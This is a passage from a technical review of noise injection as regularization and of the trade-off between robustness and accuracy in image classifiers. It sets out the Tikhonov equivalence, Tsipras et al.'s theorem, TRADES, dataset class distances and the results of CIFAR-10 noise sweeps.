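Most networks are not linear, but over a short distance a smooth one is nearly so. Let f(x) be the output for input x. Its gradient ∇f(x) gives the rate at which the output changes with each feature, and its matrix of second derivatives H(x) describes the curvature. For small noise,

f(x + ε) ≈ f(x) + ε·∇f(x) + ½εᵀH(x)ε.

Putting this into the squared error and averaging over the noise gives

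expected noisy error ≈ (f(x) − y)² + σ²‖∇f(x)‖² + σ²(f(x) − y)·tr H(x),

where tr H(x) is the sum of the second derivatives along each feature. For a linear model the gradient is w and the curvature is zero, which leads back to ridge regression.

*Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization* (Bishop, 1995) uses this expansion to show what noise does to a neural network. Tikhonov regularization penalizes a function's derivatives. The gradient term is such a penalty because it is never negative and grows with the steepness of the output. The curvature term, however, can be negative, so it could in principle reward a more sharply curved function. (The published formula has an extra factor of ½ in the curvature term, which does not affect the paper's conclusion.)

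Bishop argues that the curvature term can be dropped when the noise is small. Squared error is lowest when the output at each x equals the average label there. Small noise moves this best output by an amount proportional to σ², so at the new minimum the average of f(x) − y over the possible labels is also proportional to σ². The curvature term multiplies this average by another factor of σ², which makes the term of order σ⁴. Individual labels may still lie far from the output, because the term depends only on their average.

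The argument holds only if the noise is small, the network is flexible enough to match the average label, and training reaches the minimum. Rifai, Glorot and colleagues (2011) warn in *Adding noise to the input of a model trained with a regularized objective* that if the predictions are too high or too low on average, the curvature term can favour very high curvature and lead training to a poor solution.

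Their experiments still support the main conclusion. They trained small networks on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and compared adding noise with penalizing the gradient directly. Ordinary training misclassified 1.82% of the 10,000 clean test digits, training with noise misclassified 1.33%, and training with the gradient penalty misclassified 1.31%. The best noise had a standard deviation of 0.1 on pixel values from 0 to 1. Training with noise misclassified 49 fewer digits than ordinary training, a difference unlikely to be due to chance, but its result differed from the penalty's by only two digits. On USPS, a smaller set of digits, noise lowered the error from 5.74% to 4.85%, but this is weaker evidence because the difference is only about 18 of 2,007 images. Combining noise with the penalty gave the lowest error on both sets, 1.19% on MNIST and 4.6% on USPS.

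If noise acts like a penalty, a developer could use the penalty directly. In *Regularization and Complexity Control in Feed-forward Networks* (1995), Bishop recommends explicit regularization for most practical applications. One reason to do so is that noise acts like a penalty only on average. Reed, Marks and Oh (1992) note in *An Equivalence between Sigmoidal Gain Scaling and Training with Noisy (Jittered) Input* that training needs many more samples before the noise averages out. However, noise is easy to add to any training program, while a gradient penalty requires extra derivatives at every step.

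Most classifiers minimise cross-entropy, a loss based on the probability that the model gives to the correct class, and Bishop extends the result to it. With two classes, let p be the predicted probability of one class and a(x) the score from which the network computes it. The penalty can then be written as

½σ²p(1 − p)‖∇a(x)‖².

The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when the model gives both classes equal probability and about 0.01 when it gives one class 99%. The penalty therefore acts mostly on inputs near the decision boundary. Training can lower the penalty by making the score less steep there or by moving the boundary away from the training examples. Moving the boundary also increases the amount of noise needed to change the model's answer.

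### Sharp corners and replaced pixels

Bishop's expansion assumes a smooth function, but many networks consist of ReLU units, which output zero for a negative input and pass a positive input on unchanged. Their response has a sharp corner at zero, where no second derivative exists. Noise rounds the corner off. If Gaussian noise of standard deviation s reaches a unit whose input would otherwise be z, its average output is

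zΦ(z/s) + sφ(z/s),

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve and Φ the area under it to the left of a point. At z = 0, the average output is about 0.4s instead of zero.

In *Convergence Analysis of Two-Layer Neural Networks under Gaussian Input Masking*, Kolomyaki, Liao and colleagues (2026) use this formula to study noise that multiplies each feature by a random number close to 1. For a two-layer ReLU network, they show that the expected loss equals the loss of a smoothed network plus a penalty similar to the one in ridge regression, apart from an error term that shrinks as the noise weakens. Because the noise is proportional to the features, large features add more to the penalty than small ones. For very wide networks, they also prove that training quickly lowers the clean training loss, but only to within a margin that is smaller when the noise is weaker.

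Salt-and-pepper noise replaces pixels with black or white at random, which pulls a pixel's average value towards mid-grey, whereas Gaussian noise leaves the average unchanged. Wiemann and colleagues calculate that, for pixel values from 0 to 1, replacing a share σ of the pixels shifts a pixel with value x by σ(½ − x) on average. This shift adds to the expansion a first-order term that depends directly on the gradient of the loss. The term is zero for mid-grey pixels and can be largest for black and white ones, so salt-and-pepper noise mainly reduces a network's sensitivity to high-contrast details.

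### Noise inside the network

Noise can also enter at the hidden layers, which lie between input and output. Camuto, Willetts and colleagues (2020), in *Explicit Regularisation in Gaussian Noise Injections*, calculated its average effect. Noise in the activations of layer k reaches the output through all the later layers. Its effect therefore depends on Jₖ, the table of derivatives that gives the change in each output for a small change in each activation of layer k. For half the squared error, the main penalty is

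½ Σₖ σₖ²‖Jₖ‖²,

where σₖ is the noise level at layer k and ‖Jₖ‖² the sum of the squared entries of Jₖ. The input counts as layer 0, so Bishop's gradient penalty is the first term of the sum.

Besides the main penalty, the noise adds terms with higher derivatives. Camuto and colleagues compared these terms with the penalty in six-layer networks at 250 random starting points, with noise variances from 0.1 to 4. The penalty was larger every time, and it stayed larger through the first 100 training steps. When they trained networks on photographs of house numbers with the penalty instead of noise, the test loss followed nearly the same course. This is good evidence that the penalty captures most of the noise's effect, at least in networks of this size.

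The penalty favours functions that change slowly. A wave A·sin(ωx) has an average squared slope of A²ω²/2, so doubling its frequency quadruples its penalty. Networks trained with noise to imitate a sum of ten sine waves learned weaker high-frequency components than networks trained without it. The penalty affects later layers most, because the step from layer k − 1 to layer k contributes to the derivatives with respect to all k layers before it, and so appears in k terms of the penalty.

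Smoothing a classifier's decision boundary by injecting noise can raise or lower its clean accuracy. Accuracy improves if the boundary was irregular because the network had fitted individual training examples, but falls if the true boundary between two classes is intricate and smoothing removes detail that the classifier needs.

A network can become less sensitive to additive noise in its hidden layers without becoming any smoother as a function of its input. In a ReLU network, doubling the weights into a layer and halving the weights out of it leaves every clean prediction unchanged. The activations double, but the noise stays the same size, so its effect on the output is halved. Noise proportional to the activations prevents this because it grows with them.

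Weight noise also has two opposing effects. *Incorruptible Neural Networks* (2026) analyzes them with a PAC-Bayes bound, an upper limit on the loss on new data that holds with high probability. More training noise raises the bound's expected training loss but lowers its complexity term, which depends on ‖w‖²/σ². The bound is lowest when the noise level balances the two, much as the best ridge penalty balances bias and variance.

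### Noise that follows the shape of the data

Ordinary Gaussian noise varies equally in every direction, but real data usually vary in far fewer directions than they have features. Most combinations of pixel values look like static, and photographs of real objects lie close to a lower-dimensional curved surface, or *manifold*, within the space of all images. If the manifold has d dimensions and the input has D, on average only d/D of the noise's squared length lies along the manifold. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so if its manifold had 30 dimensions, about 99% of the noise's squared length would be perpendicular to it on average.

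*Staying on the Manifold* (Jacobsen, Gegenfurtner and Arvanitidis, 2025) tested three kinds of noise that stay on or near the manifold. The simplest removes the part of the noise that points away from the manifold. Training with it penalises only the gradient along the manifold, so the model's output may still change steeply in other directions. The other two move the input along the manifold, either on the shortest path (geodesic noise) or in many small random steps (Brownian motion).

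The researchers trained small networks to predict a number at each point of a curved surface in three dimensions, mostly from 200 training points. The result was clearest on the Swiss roll, a sheet rolled into a spiral. Ordinary noise left the test error at 1.00 times its value without noise, while noise along the tangent reduced it to 0.62 times that value, geodesic noise to 0.47 and Brownian motion to 0.46. Ordinary noise can push a point across the gap to the next turn of the spiral, where the correct answer is different.

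On the five other surfaces, the differences were within the margins of uncertainty. Ordinary noise did best on the plain sphere, and on a thin ring all four kinds of noise did slightly worse than no noise. The comparison used the best noise level for each kind of noise, which slightly overstates how well they all work. The method therefore seems useful mainly for strongly curved data. It also requires a developer to know or estimate the manifold first, which is much harder for photographs than for a Swiss roll.

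Training with noise along the manifold may do little for robustness to ordinary noise, because a faulty sensor, for example, adds noise in every direction, including the many that this training does not penalise. The choice of training noise can therefore favour accuracy on clean inputs or on noisy ones, even when the noise's overall strength stays the same.

### Stronger noise blurs the labels

The expansions above hold for weak noise. Reed and colleagues show that training with input noise, weak or strong, replaces the target function with a version blurred by the noise. At each noisy input, the best prediction under squared error is the average label of the clean inputs it could have come from, weighted by how likely each one is.

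Injected noise can make a model ignore a small class completely. Suppose inputs are spread evenly along a line and every label is negative except in one narrow positive stripe. Once the noise level exceeds about 0.74 times the width of the stripe, a noisy input is more likely than not to have started outside the stripe, even if it lands at the exact centre. The best rule for noisy inputs then answers "negative" everywhere, so it misclassifies every clean input in the stripe. At lower noise levels, the rule still answers "positive" in a region narrower than the stripe.

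### Why more noise costs accuracy even with unlimited data

In the regression example, noise helped by making up for scarce data. With unlimited data, v is zero and any amount of noise raises the clean error. A second invented example shows how much noise can lower clean accuracy.

In a simple example, the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Feature 1 has mean y and standard deviation 1. Feature 2 has mean 0.1y and standard deviation 0.05. In a photograph of an animal, feature 1 could be a rough measure of body shape, which differs a lot between two species but also varies a lot within each. Feature 2 could be a fine texture in the fur that differs slightly but very consistently. On clean inputs, feature 1 alone gives an accuracy of 84.1% and feature 2 gives 97.7%. With noise of standard deviation 0.5 added to both, feature 1 still gives 81.4%, but feature 2 gives only 57.9%, not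 much better than guessing.

A linear rule answers +1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is positive and −1 otherwise. With training noise of standard deviation σ on both features, the best weights are

w₁ = 1/(1 + σ²) and w₂ = 0.1/(0.0025 + σ²).

Each weight is the feature's mean for y = +1 divided by its total variance. If the test noise has standard deviation s, the accuracy of the rule is

Φ((w₁ + 0.1w₂)/√(w₁²(1 + s²) + w₂²(0.0025 + s²))).

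These formulas use the true distribution of the data, so they describe what training would find with an unlimited number of examples.

| Training noise (σ) | w₂/w₁ | Clean accuracy (s = 0) | Noisy accuracy (s = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 98.7% | 59.8% |
| 0.05 | 20 | 98.3% | 61.7% |
| 0.2 | 2.4 | 89.2% | 77.3% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 85.3% | 82.0% |

Without training noise, the rule mainly uses feature 2, whose weight is 40 times that of feature 1. Noise of 0.05 halves this ratio and hardly changes either accuracy. At 0.2 the noise is four times the natural spread of feature 2, and clean accuracy drops by 9 points as the rule shifts towards feature 1. At 0.5 the rule barely uses feature 2, and its clean accuracy is only about a point higher than with feature 1 alone.

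For Gaussian features like these, the linear rule in each row is the best possible rule at the noise level it was trained on. No classifier can exceed 98.7% accuracy on clean inputs or 82.0% at a noise level of 0.5. Neither more data nor a more flexible model trained at a single noise level would change the figures in the table.

### One rule for two distributions

The conflict in this example arises because one rule has to handle two distributions of inputs. The best weight ratio is 40 for clean inputs and 0.5 for noisy ones, and a single set of weights cannot have both ratios. A rule that also had each input's noise level could use the matching ratio, and would reach 98.7% accuracy on clean inputs and 82.0% on noisy ones, with no loss on either.

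If half of all inputs are noisy, the rule trained without noise has an expected accuracy of 79.3%, compared with 83.7% for the rule trained at 0.5 and 90.4% for the rule that is given the noise level.

The standard rule loses 38.9 points of accuracy when noise of 0.5 is added, and this comparison also splits that loss into two parts. The rule loses 22.2 points because its weights are wrong for noisy inputs, and better training could in principle recover them. It loses the other 16.7 because the noise has destroyed information about the label, which no training can restore.

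In practice, a classifier isn't given the noise level of an input, but the input often contains evidence of it. In the example, feature 2 is more than 0.25 from zero in only about 1 in 740 clean inputs, but in 63% of inputs at a noise level of 0.5. A classifier that uses the weights for noisy inputs when feature 2 is more than 0.25 from zero, and the weights for clean inputs otherwise, keeps a clean accuracy of 98.7% and reaches about 73% on noisy inputs. The rule trained at 0.05 does worse on both. The switching classifier still falls 9 points short of the 82.0% limit because feature 2 is within 0.25 of zero in the other 37% of noisy inputs, so it uses the clean weights for them.

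Noise is much easier to detect in an image than in an input with only two features, because it affects thousands of pixels. A flexible network trained on both clean and noisy images might therefore learn to treat them differently. That would fit the CIFAR-10 results of Ramírez-Agudelo and colleagues, whose networks did about equally well on clean and noisy images after training on a mixture of the two.

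A network trained on both clean and noisy images may not fully separate the two. In one run, Wiemann and colleagues alternated ten passes through clean images with five passes through images in which noise had replaced 65% of the pixels. Each switch to noisy images caused a sharp but brief fall in accuracy on clean images. If the network had fully separated the two kinds, training on noisy images should have changed its answers on clean ones very little. Even so, by the end of training it was more accurate on clean images than a network that had seen only clean ones.

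## Whether the trade-off is unavoidable

In the two-feature example of noise injection, a rule that was given each input's noise level lost no clean accuracy. Real classifiers usually lose some, and researchers disagree about why. If the data themselves cause the trade-off, no classifier can avoid it. If the cause is too few examples, too simple a model or a poor training method, better engineering could remove it. Most of the theory deals with adversarial attacks, so we also need to check whether each argument applies to random noise.

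### One reliable feature and many weak ones

The best-known argument that the trade-off is unavoidable is in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018). It uses a distribution in which the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Feature 1 equals y with probability p, say 0.95, and −y otherwise. Each of d further features is Gaussian with mean ηy and variance 1, where η is small. Each of these d features alone predicts the label poorly, but their average has a standard deviation of only 1/√d. If η is 3/√d, the average has the correct sign more than 99% of the time.

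The attacker may change every feature by up to ε, where ε is at least 2η. The theorem states that a classifier with a clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ has

adversarial accuracy ≤ δ · p/(1 − p).

With p = 0.95, the factor p/(1 − p) is 19. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy therefore has at most 19% adversarial accuracy, and one with 96% has at most 76%.

The proof needs only one attack, which subtracts 2ηy from every weak feature. The mean of these features changes from ηy to −ηy, exactly as if the input belonged to the other class, while feature 1 stays the same. Let u be the classifier's error rate on clean inputs whose feature 1 is right, and v its error rate on clean inputs whose feature 1 is wrong. Then

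clean error = p·u + (1 − p)·v.

Consider an attacked input whose feature 1 is right. It has the same distribution as a clean input of the other class whose feature 1 is wrong. The classifier can't tell the two apart, so it answers both in the same way, and an answer that is wrong for the clean input is right for the attacked one. Its accuracy on these attacked inputs is therefore v. By the same reasoning, its accuracy is u on attacked inputs whose feature 1 is wrong, so

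adversarial accuracy = p·v + (1 − p)·u.

If the clean error is small, u and v must also be small, and so must adversarial accuracy. Because p is at least one half, multiplying the clean error by p/(1 − p) gives p·v plus at least (1 − p)·u, which proves the bound.

A classifier that uses only feature 1 reaches the bound exactly. Its accuracy is 95% with or without an attack, as long as ε is below 1 and therefore too small to change the feature's sign. The conflict is severe only for a developer who insists on the last few points of clean accuracy, because going from 99% to 95% raises adversarial accuracy from at most 19% to 95%.

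The theorem holds for every classifier and any amount of data, but only for one invented distribution. *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, 2026) describes it as a result about linear classifiers, but the proof doesn't assume linearity. The abstract of the conference version by Tsipras and colleagues states that an inherent tension exists, while another version states that one may exist. The second wording fits the proof better, since the proof doesn't establish whether photographs resemble this distribution.

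### Random noise averages out

Random noise does far less damage than an attack in this kind of example. A classifier that ignores feature 1 can predict the label from the sign of the average of 100 weak features. With η = 0.2, this average has mean 0.2y and standard deviation 0.1, so the classifier is right on 97.7% of clean inputs. Adding Gaussian noise with σ = 1 to every feature at test time raises the standard deviation of the average to 0.14 and lowers accuracy to 92.1%. An attacker who shifts every feature by 0.4 against the label moves the mean to −0.2y and lowers accuracy to 2.3%.

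The attacker shifts each feature by 0.4, less than half the typical size of the noise (σ = 1). Because these shifts are coordinated, they move the average of the 100 features by the full 0.4. Random noise mostly cancels out across the features and moves their average by only about 0.1. It would need a σ of about 7.8 to bring accuracy down to 60%, and no amount of it would bring accuracy below 50%.

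With more features, more of the noise cancels. In a similar example from *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015), a linear classifier's robustness to random noise increases with the number of dimensions, while its robustness to attack stays constant. At 2,500 dimensions, the classifier is at least 15 times as robust to random noise as to attack.

With feature 1 included again, the table compares three rules to show how much each kind of robustness reduces clean accuracy. The first is the best rule for clean inputs, which outputs +1 if 2.94 times the sign of feature 1 plus 0.4 times the sum of the weak features is positive. The second is the best rule when the weak features carry noise of σ = 1, which gives their sum a weight of 0.2 instead. The third uses feature 1 alone.

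| Rule | Clean accuracy | Noisy accuracy (σ = 1) | Accuracy under a shift of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best for clean inputs | 99.2% | 96.6% | 9.8% |
| Best for noisy inputs | 98.5% | 97.6% | 28.4% |
| Feature 1 only | 95.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |

The best rule for noisy inputs loses 0.7 points of clean accuracy, and full protection from the attack loses 4.2. A classifier can avoid the smaller loss by switching weights when it detects noise, as in the two-feature example. Here the sum of the squared weak features distinguishes noisy inputs from clean ones about 99% of the time, which is enough to keep accuracy at almost exactly 99.2% on clean inputs and 97.6% on noisy ones. No such check can work against the attack, because an attacked input looks just like a clean input with the opposite label. Theorems about attacks therefore don't directly apply to noise injection.

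A similar contrast appears on photographs. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, trained networks to withstand most perturbations within a limit instead of all. On CIFAR-10, with random changes of up to 8/255 of the pixel range, their method raised noisy accuracy from 91.3% to 93.8% and lowered clean accuracy from 94.4% to 93.8%. Its adversarial accuracy was only 0.7%. Ordinary adversarial training reached 47.1%, but its clean accuracy was 84.4%.

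Robey and colleagues also prove that, for two Gaussian classes with d features, a classifier allowed to fail on some fixed share of perturbations, however small, has a lowest possible error under perturbation that exceeds the lowest possible clean error by an amount that shrinks in proportion to 1/√d. If the classifier isn't allowed to fail on any perturbation, the gap doesn't shrink. This gap is an accuracy drop, because it compares error under perturbation with error on clean inputs, though they present it as a trade-off between accuracy and robustness. When the two classes are equally common, their formulas give the same classifier in every case, so robustness doesn't lower clean accuracy, even when the perturbations are attacks.

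### The TRADES loss

When a conflict does exist, a developer can choose how to settle it. Zhang, Xing and colleagues designed the training loss TRADES for this purpose, starting from the split of adversarial error into natural and boundary error. For an input x with label y, the loss is

L(f(x), y) + (1/λ) · max L(f(x), f(x′)),

where L is cross-entropy, f(x) is the network's prediction, and the maximum is over all inputs x′ within the attack limit. The first term is low if the prediction for the clean input is right. The second is low if the predictions for x and x′ agree, whether or not they are right, so it needs no label.

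Training only approximates the maximum. The algorithm starts its search from x plus a tiny amount of Gaussian noise, because the second term has zero gradient at x itself. It then takes several steps that increase the disagreement between the two predictions, while staying within the limit.

The weight 1/λ sets the balance. In the example of alternating stripes, a weight near zero leads to the best classifier for clean inputs, and a very large weight leads to the one that always answers "positive". On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 gave these results:

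| Weight (1/λ) | Clean accuracy | Adversarial accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 0.2 | 89.6% | 37.7% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

Each further point of accuracy under attack requires giving up more clean accuracy. The step from 0.1 to 0.2 loses less than 2 points of clean accuracy and gains 11 points under attack, so it raises overall accuracy if attackers alter more than about 14% of inputs. The step from 1 to 5 loses about 5 points and gains 6, so it raises overall accuracy only if they alter more than 47%. On MNIST's handwritten digits, going from 0.1 to 5 lowered clean accuracy by only a quarter of a point and raised accuracy under attack by 4.6 points. Zhang, Xing and colleagues suggest that this is because digits are an easier task.

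An earlier method used a similar loss but made x′ by adding Gaussian noise to x. When Zhang, Xing and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10, it had 94.6% clean accuracy and 0.15% adversarial accuracy. TRADES with a weight of 6 had 84.9% and 56.6%, and a standard model had 95.3% clean accuracy. Training for agreement under random noise therefore reduced clean accuracy only slightly, but it gave almost no protection from attack.

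### Distances between image classes

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) asked whether real images of different classes are ever as close together as the alternating stripes. They defined the distance between two images as the largest difference in any pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. For every training and test image, they found the nearest training image of a different class.

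| Dataset | Twice the usual attack limit | Smallest distance between training images | Smallest distance from test to training images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.200 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

Attacks can turn two images of different classes into the same image only if the distance between them is at most twice the attack limit. All the distances in the table are larger than that, though the one for SVHN's training images is only 50% larger. Yang and colleagues left out a few exceptions. In SVHN, for instance, they removed both copies of an image that had conflicting labels and one very noisy image, three of 73,257 examples in all.

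Yang and colleagues also prove that if every pair of classes is at least 2r apart, there is a classifier that is always right, even when an attacker changes the input by less than r. This classifier chooses the class whose nearest possible member is closest to the input. A clean input is itself a possible member of its own class and is at least 2r from every other class. After a change of less than r, it is still less than r from its own class and more than r from the others, so the classifier's answer stays the same. They conclude that the trade-off in image classification results from current training methods and is not intrinsic.

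The proof is sound, but it requires whole classes to be separated, including images that nobody has collected. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements cover only existing datasets. This limitation matters for the distribution with one reliable feature and many weak ones. With 100 weak features and an attack limit of 0.4, two inputs of different classes can conflict if they differ by less than 0.8 in every feature. The probability of this is below 1 in 10³⁸ for a random pair, and a dataset of 60,000 examples has only about 900 million pairs from different classes. The dataset would therefore almost certainly pass the distance test, even though no classifier can be both very accurate and robust on new inputs from this distribution.

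People are often cited as proof that a classifier can be both robust and accurate, since they hardly notice such small changes to a picture. Tsipras and colleagues reply that people score lower than networks on some benchmarks, possibly because the networks use brittle features that people ignore. If so, a network that stopped using those features would lose accuracy too.

Even if an ideal classifier exists, training may not find it. The classifier in the proof requires the distance to every possible cat or truck, while training provides only a finite set of examples. In Yang and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained network correctly classified about 93% of training images under attack but only 43.5% of test images under attack. Its clean accuracy was 99.8% in training and 83.5% in testing, compared with 100% and 93.8% for a standard network. The adversarially trained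 network had ample capacity to fit its examples but generalized poorly. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) likewise identifies generalization as the difficulty in learning robust classifiers, and stresses the amount of training data.

Yang and colleagues narrowed this gap with dropout, which adds noise inside the network by switching off a random selection of units at each training step. On SVHN, adding dropout to a version of TRADES raised clean accuracy from 91.9% to 94.1% and adversarial accuracy from 54.4% to 62.4%. The version without dropout had therefore not reached the best results possible with this data. A standard network with dropout still had higher clean accuracy, at 96.7%.

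### How correct examples can raise the error

Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, show that adding correctly labelled examples can make a robust model less accurate, even in linear regression. This seems more surprising than a loss of accuracy caused by a shortage of data.

Their example has three features and a single training input, (0, 0, 1). The true weights are (1, 0, 1), so the correct output is 1. Many sets of weights fit this input, and the training method picks the one with the smallest sum of squares, (0, 0, 1), which gets only the first weight wrong. Adding the input (1, 1, 0), whose correct output is also 1, changes the chosen weights to (½, ½, 1). The first weight is now closer to its true value, but the second is no longer correct.

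Whether adding the example raises the error on clean inputs depends on how much each feature varies. Suppose the features are uncorrelated, and the first has an average squared value of 1 and the second 10. The clean squared error was 1 before the example was added and is ¼ · 1 + ¼ · 10 = 2.75 after. The new example was correct, but the preference for small weights spread its effect over both features, including the second, whose weight was already correct and whose weight errors count ten times as much. With enough examples to determine all three weights, the error would be zero.

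Raghunathan and colleagues give a more visual example, in which the true function is a staircase. A curve fitted to a few points is almost a straight line and follows the staircase well overall. Adding points close to the originals, with the correct outputs, forces the curve to be flat on each step that contains a training point. The curve has to bend to do this, and the bends can take it far from the staircase elsewhere.

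If scarce data cause the loss of clean accuracy, the loss should shrink as the training set grows, and Raghunathan and colleagues observed this on CIFAR-10. But Tsipras and colleagues had earlier found, most clearly on MNIST, that adversarial training raised clean accuracy when examples were few and lowered it when there were many. The two findings may come from different parts of the same curve. Raghunathan and colleagues cite a theoretical study by Min and colleagues (2020), in which the loss under a weak attack first grows with the amount of data, then shrinks, and vanishes when data are unlimited.

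The extra data can be unlabelled. In *robust self-training*, a developer trains a standard model on the labelled examples and uses it to label many unlabelled inputs. The developer then trains a second model on both sets, with a loss that rewards correct answers on clean inputs and consistent answers under perturbation. For linear regression without label errors, and with unlimited unlabelled inputs, Raghunathan and colleagues prove that the second model's clean error is no higher than the first's and that perturbing the inputs doesn't raise the second model's error. *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019) reports that the method removes most of the trade-off in the staircase example.

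On CIFAR-10, the method reduced the loss of clean accuracy but did not eliminate it. With 500,000 unlabelled images, it raised an adversarially trained network's clean accuracy from 87.3% to 91.8% and its adversarial accuracy from 45.8% to 58.5%. A standard model had 95.2% clean accuracy without the unlabelled images and 96.4% with them. The gap between standard and adversarially trained models with the same data fell from 7.9 points to 4.6.

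The trade-off also depends on the kind of perturbation. In another experiment, Raghunathan and colleagues trained a network on randomly rotated and shifted images. Even without self-training, its clean accuracy was 95.1%, higher than the standard model's 94.6%. Self-training raised it to 95.8%.

### Sorting the causes

These arguments conflict less than their titles suggest, because they describe different causes with different remedies.

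| Cause | Example | What would reduce the clean loss |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution | One reliable feature and many weak ones | A smaller attack limit, or more informative inputs |
| Sample size | The staircase | More examples, with or without labels |
| Model class | Linear classifiers that can't round their inputs | A more flexible model |
| Training method | TRADES without dropout | A better loss, search or form of regularization |

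If the data distribution causes the trade-off, the loss of clean accuracy remains even with unlimited data. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves this for a simple type of model that learns a task from examples in its input. Except in special cases, adversarial training leaves the model with a fixed amount of extra clean error however many examples it receives. The trade-off can also be confined to part of a dataset. In a simple model analysed in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026), some examples have a signal weaker than the attack limit. Adding more of them to adversarial training raises clean accuracy but lowers adversarial accuracy on examples of this kind.

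*Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity* (Nakkiran, 2019) argues that the trade-off can depend on the model class. In its first example, each feature equals the label y (+1 or −1) with probability 0.51 and −y with probability 0.49, and an attacker may change each feature by up to ½. With 10,000 features, the sign of their sum is right 97.7% of the time. Uniform random noise of up to ½ lowers this only to 97.3%, but the attack makes nearly every answer wrong. Rounding every feature to −1 or +1 before summing undoes the attack and restores accuracy to 97.7%. Nakkiran proves that no linear classifier can come close to this accuracy under attack. In a second example, any robust classifier needs exponentially more computing time than a fragile one.

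Morris and colleagues examine the opposite extreme, where the decision boundary can have any shape, and compare the most robust boundary with the one that is best for clean inputs. For small attack limits ε, the distance between the two is at most proportional to ε if the clean boundary is smooth, and to √ε if it has corners. The loss in clean accuracy is even smaller, because both labels are almost equally likely near the clean boundary. This is compatible with the theorem about weak features, because the bound assumes that the class probabilities vary smoothly and its constant depends on the distribution, so the loss can still be large if ε is not small enough. The guarantee for finite data also requires a number of examples that grows exponentially with the number of features, which is impossible to collect for photographs.

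Lack of flexibility is a weak explanation for the trade-off in large image networks because, as Raghunathan and colleagues point out, such networks can fit even random labels. But a training method can restrict a flexible network. Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, write that many methods gain robustness through stronger regularization or reduced capacity, which lowers clean accuracy. They also describe a failure of fast adversarial training, which uses a single step of fixed size to find each attack. The network can learn to resist attacks of exactly that size while failing against smaller ones, and varying the step size prevents this.

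For image classifiers, sample size and training method seem to account for a good part of the loss in clean accuracy. Unlabelled images and dropout each raised both clean and adversarial accuracy, which would be impossible if the earlier models had already reached the limit set by the data. *VanillaBench* also finds that recent robust models are closer to standard accuracy than early ones, though still well short of it. Nobody has shown how much of the remaining gap better training could close. There is more reason to expect a small loss with random noise, but its size on real images depends on the noise level and on how the noise is added during training.

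## Image classifiers trained on noisy inputs

Experimenters use a noise sweep to measure how noise injection affects accuracy on photographs. They train the same network many times, changing one noise setting each time, and test every version on both clean and noisy images. In published results, the effect on clean accuracy ranges from a loss of several points to a small gain.

### How a noise sweep works

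The main settings are the kind of noise, its level and the share of training images that receive it. Tests should raise the level until accuracy falls, because otherwise the best level may be higher than any tested. *Variational Kernel Design for Internal Noise* (2026), which injects noise inside a network instead of into its inputs, reports that accuracy on corrupted ImageNet pictures collapses once the noise strength reaches 0.27.

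The share of noisy images determines how much the clean ones count. Alfadly, Bibi and Ghanem (2019), in *Analytical Moment Regularizer for Gaussian Robust Networks*, write the training loss as

clean loss + α · noisy loss.

If a share s of the images is noisy, α equals s/(1 − s). With 10% noisy images, the noisy loss counts one ninth as much as the clean loss. With 50%, the two count equally, and with 100%, the clean loss disappears.

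Test noise is matched if it is of the same kind and strength as the training noise. A matched test gives the most favourable result, and only a mismatched test can show whether the network is also robust to other disturbances. Each setting also needs several training runs, because the starting weights and the order of the images are random. The variation between runs is in addition to the sampling error of the test set.

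### A sweep over three disturbances

Ramírez-Agudelo and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center ran their CIFAR-10 experiment as part of a larger set of experiments with the ResNet-18 network. They used 45,000 images for training, 5,000 for choosing the best checkpoint from each run, and the standard 10,000 for testing. They tried two kinds of noise as well as blur, which removes fine detail by averaging neighbouring pixels.

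| Disturbance | Mild | Moderate | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise (σ) | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Salt-and-pepper noise (share of pixels replaced) | 5% | 10% | 20% |
| Gaussian blur (width in pixels) | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 |

The paper gives no pixel scale for the Gaussian σ, though pixel values are usually scaled from 0 to 1. For each of the nine combinations, the researchers disturbed 0, 5, 10, 15, 20, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the training images and trained ten networks. They tested each network only on clean images and on images with the same disturbance at the same strength.

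The four-cell example came from the strong salt-and-pepper setting, where a share of 10 to 20% raised accuracy on noisy images from about 25% to about 91%. Larger shares added little. Clean accuracy stayed near 92% with mild noise and near 91% with strong noise. The loss in clean accuracy is about as large as the gain from doubling the training time. The standard network reached 92.9% after 100 passes through the data, the length used in the sweep, and 94.2% after 200. The sweep doesn't show whether longer training would have narrowed or widened the loss.

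Training with Gaussian noise at σ = 0.1 hardly affected clean accuracy, but at σ = 0.3 and 0.5 clean accuracy fell as the share of noisy training images grew. Accuracy on noisy images improved substantially when only 5% of the training images (2,250) were noisy. This accuracy was lowest at σ = 0.5, and the researchers suggest that such strong noise may regularize the network too much. A simpler explanation is that the test was harder, since its images also had noise at σ = 0.5. Because the test noise changed along with the training noise, the three levels do not form one trade-off curve.

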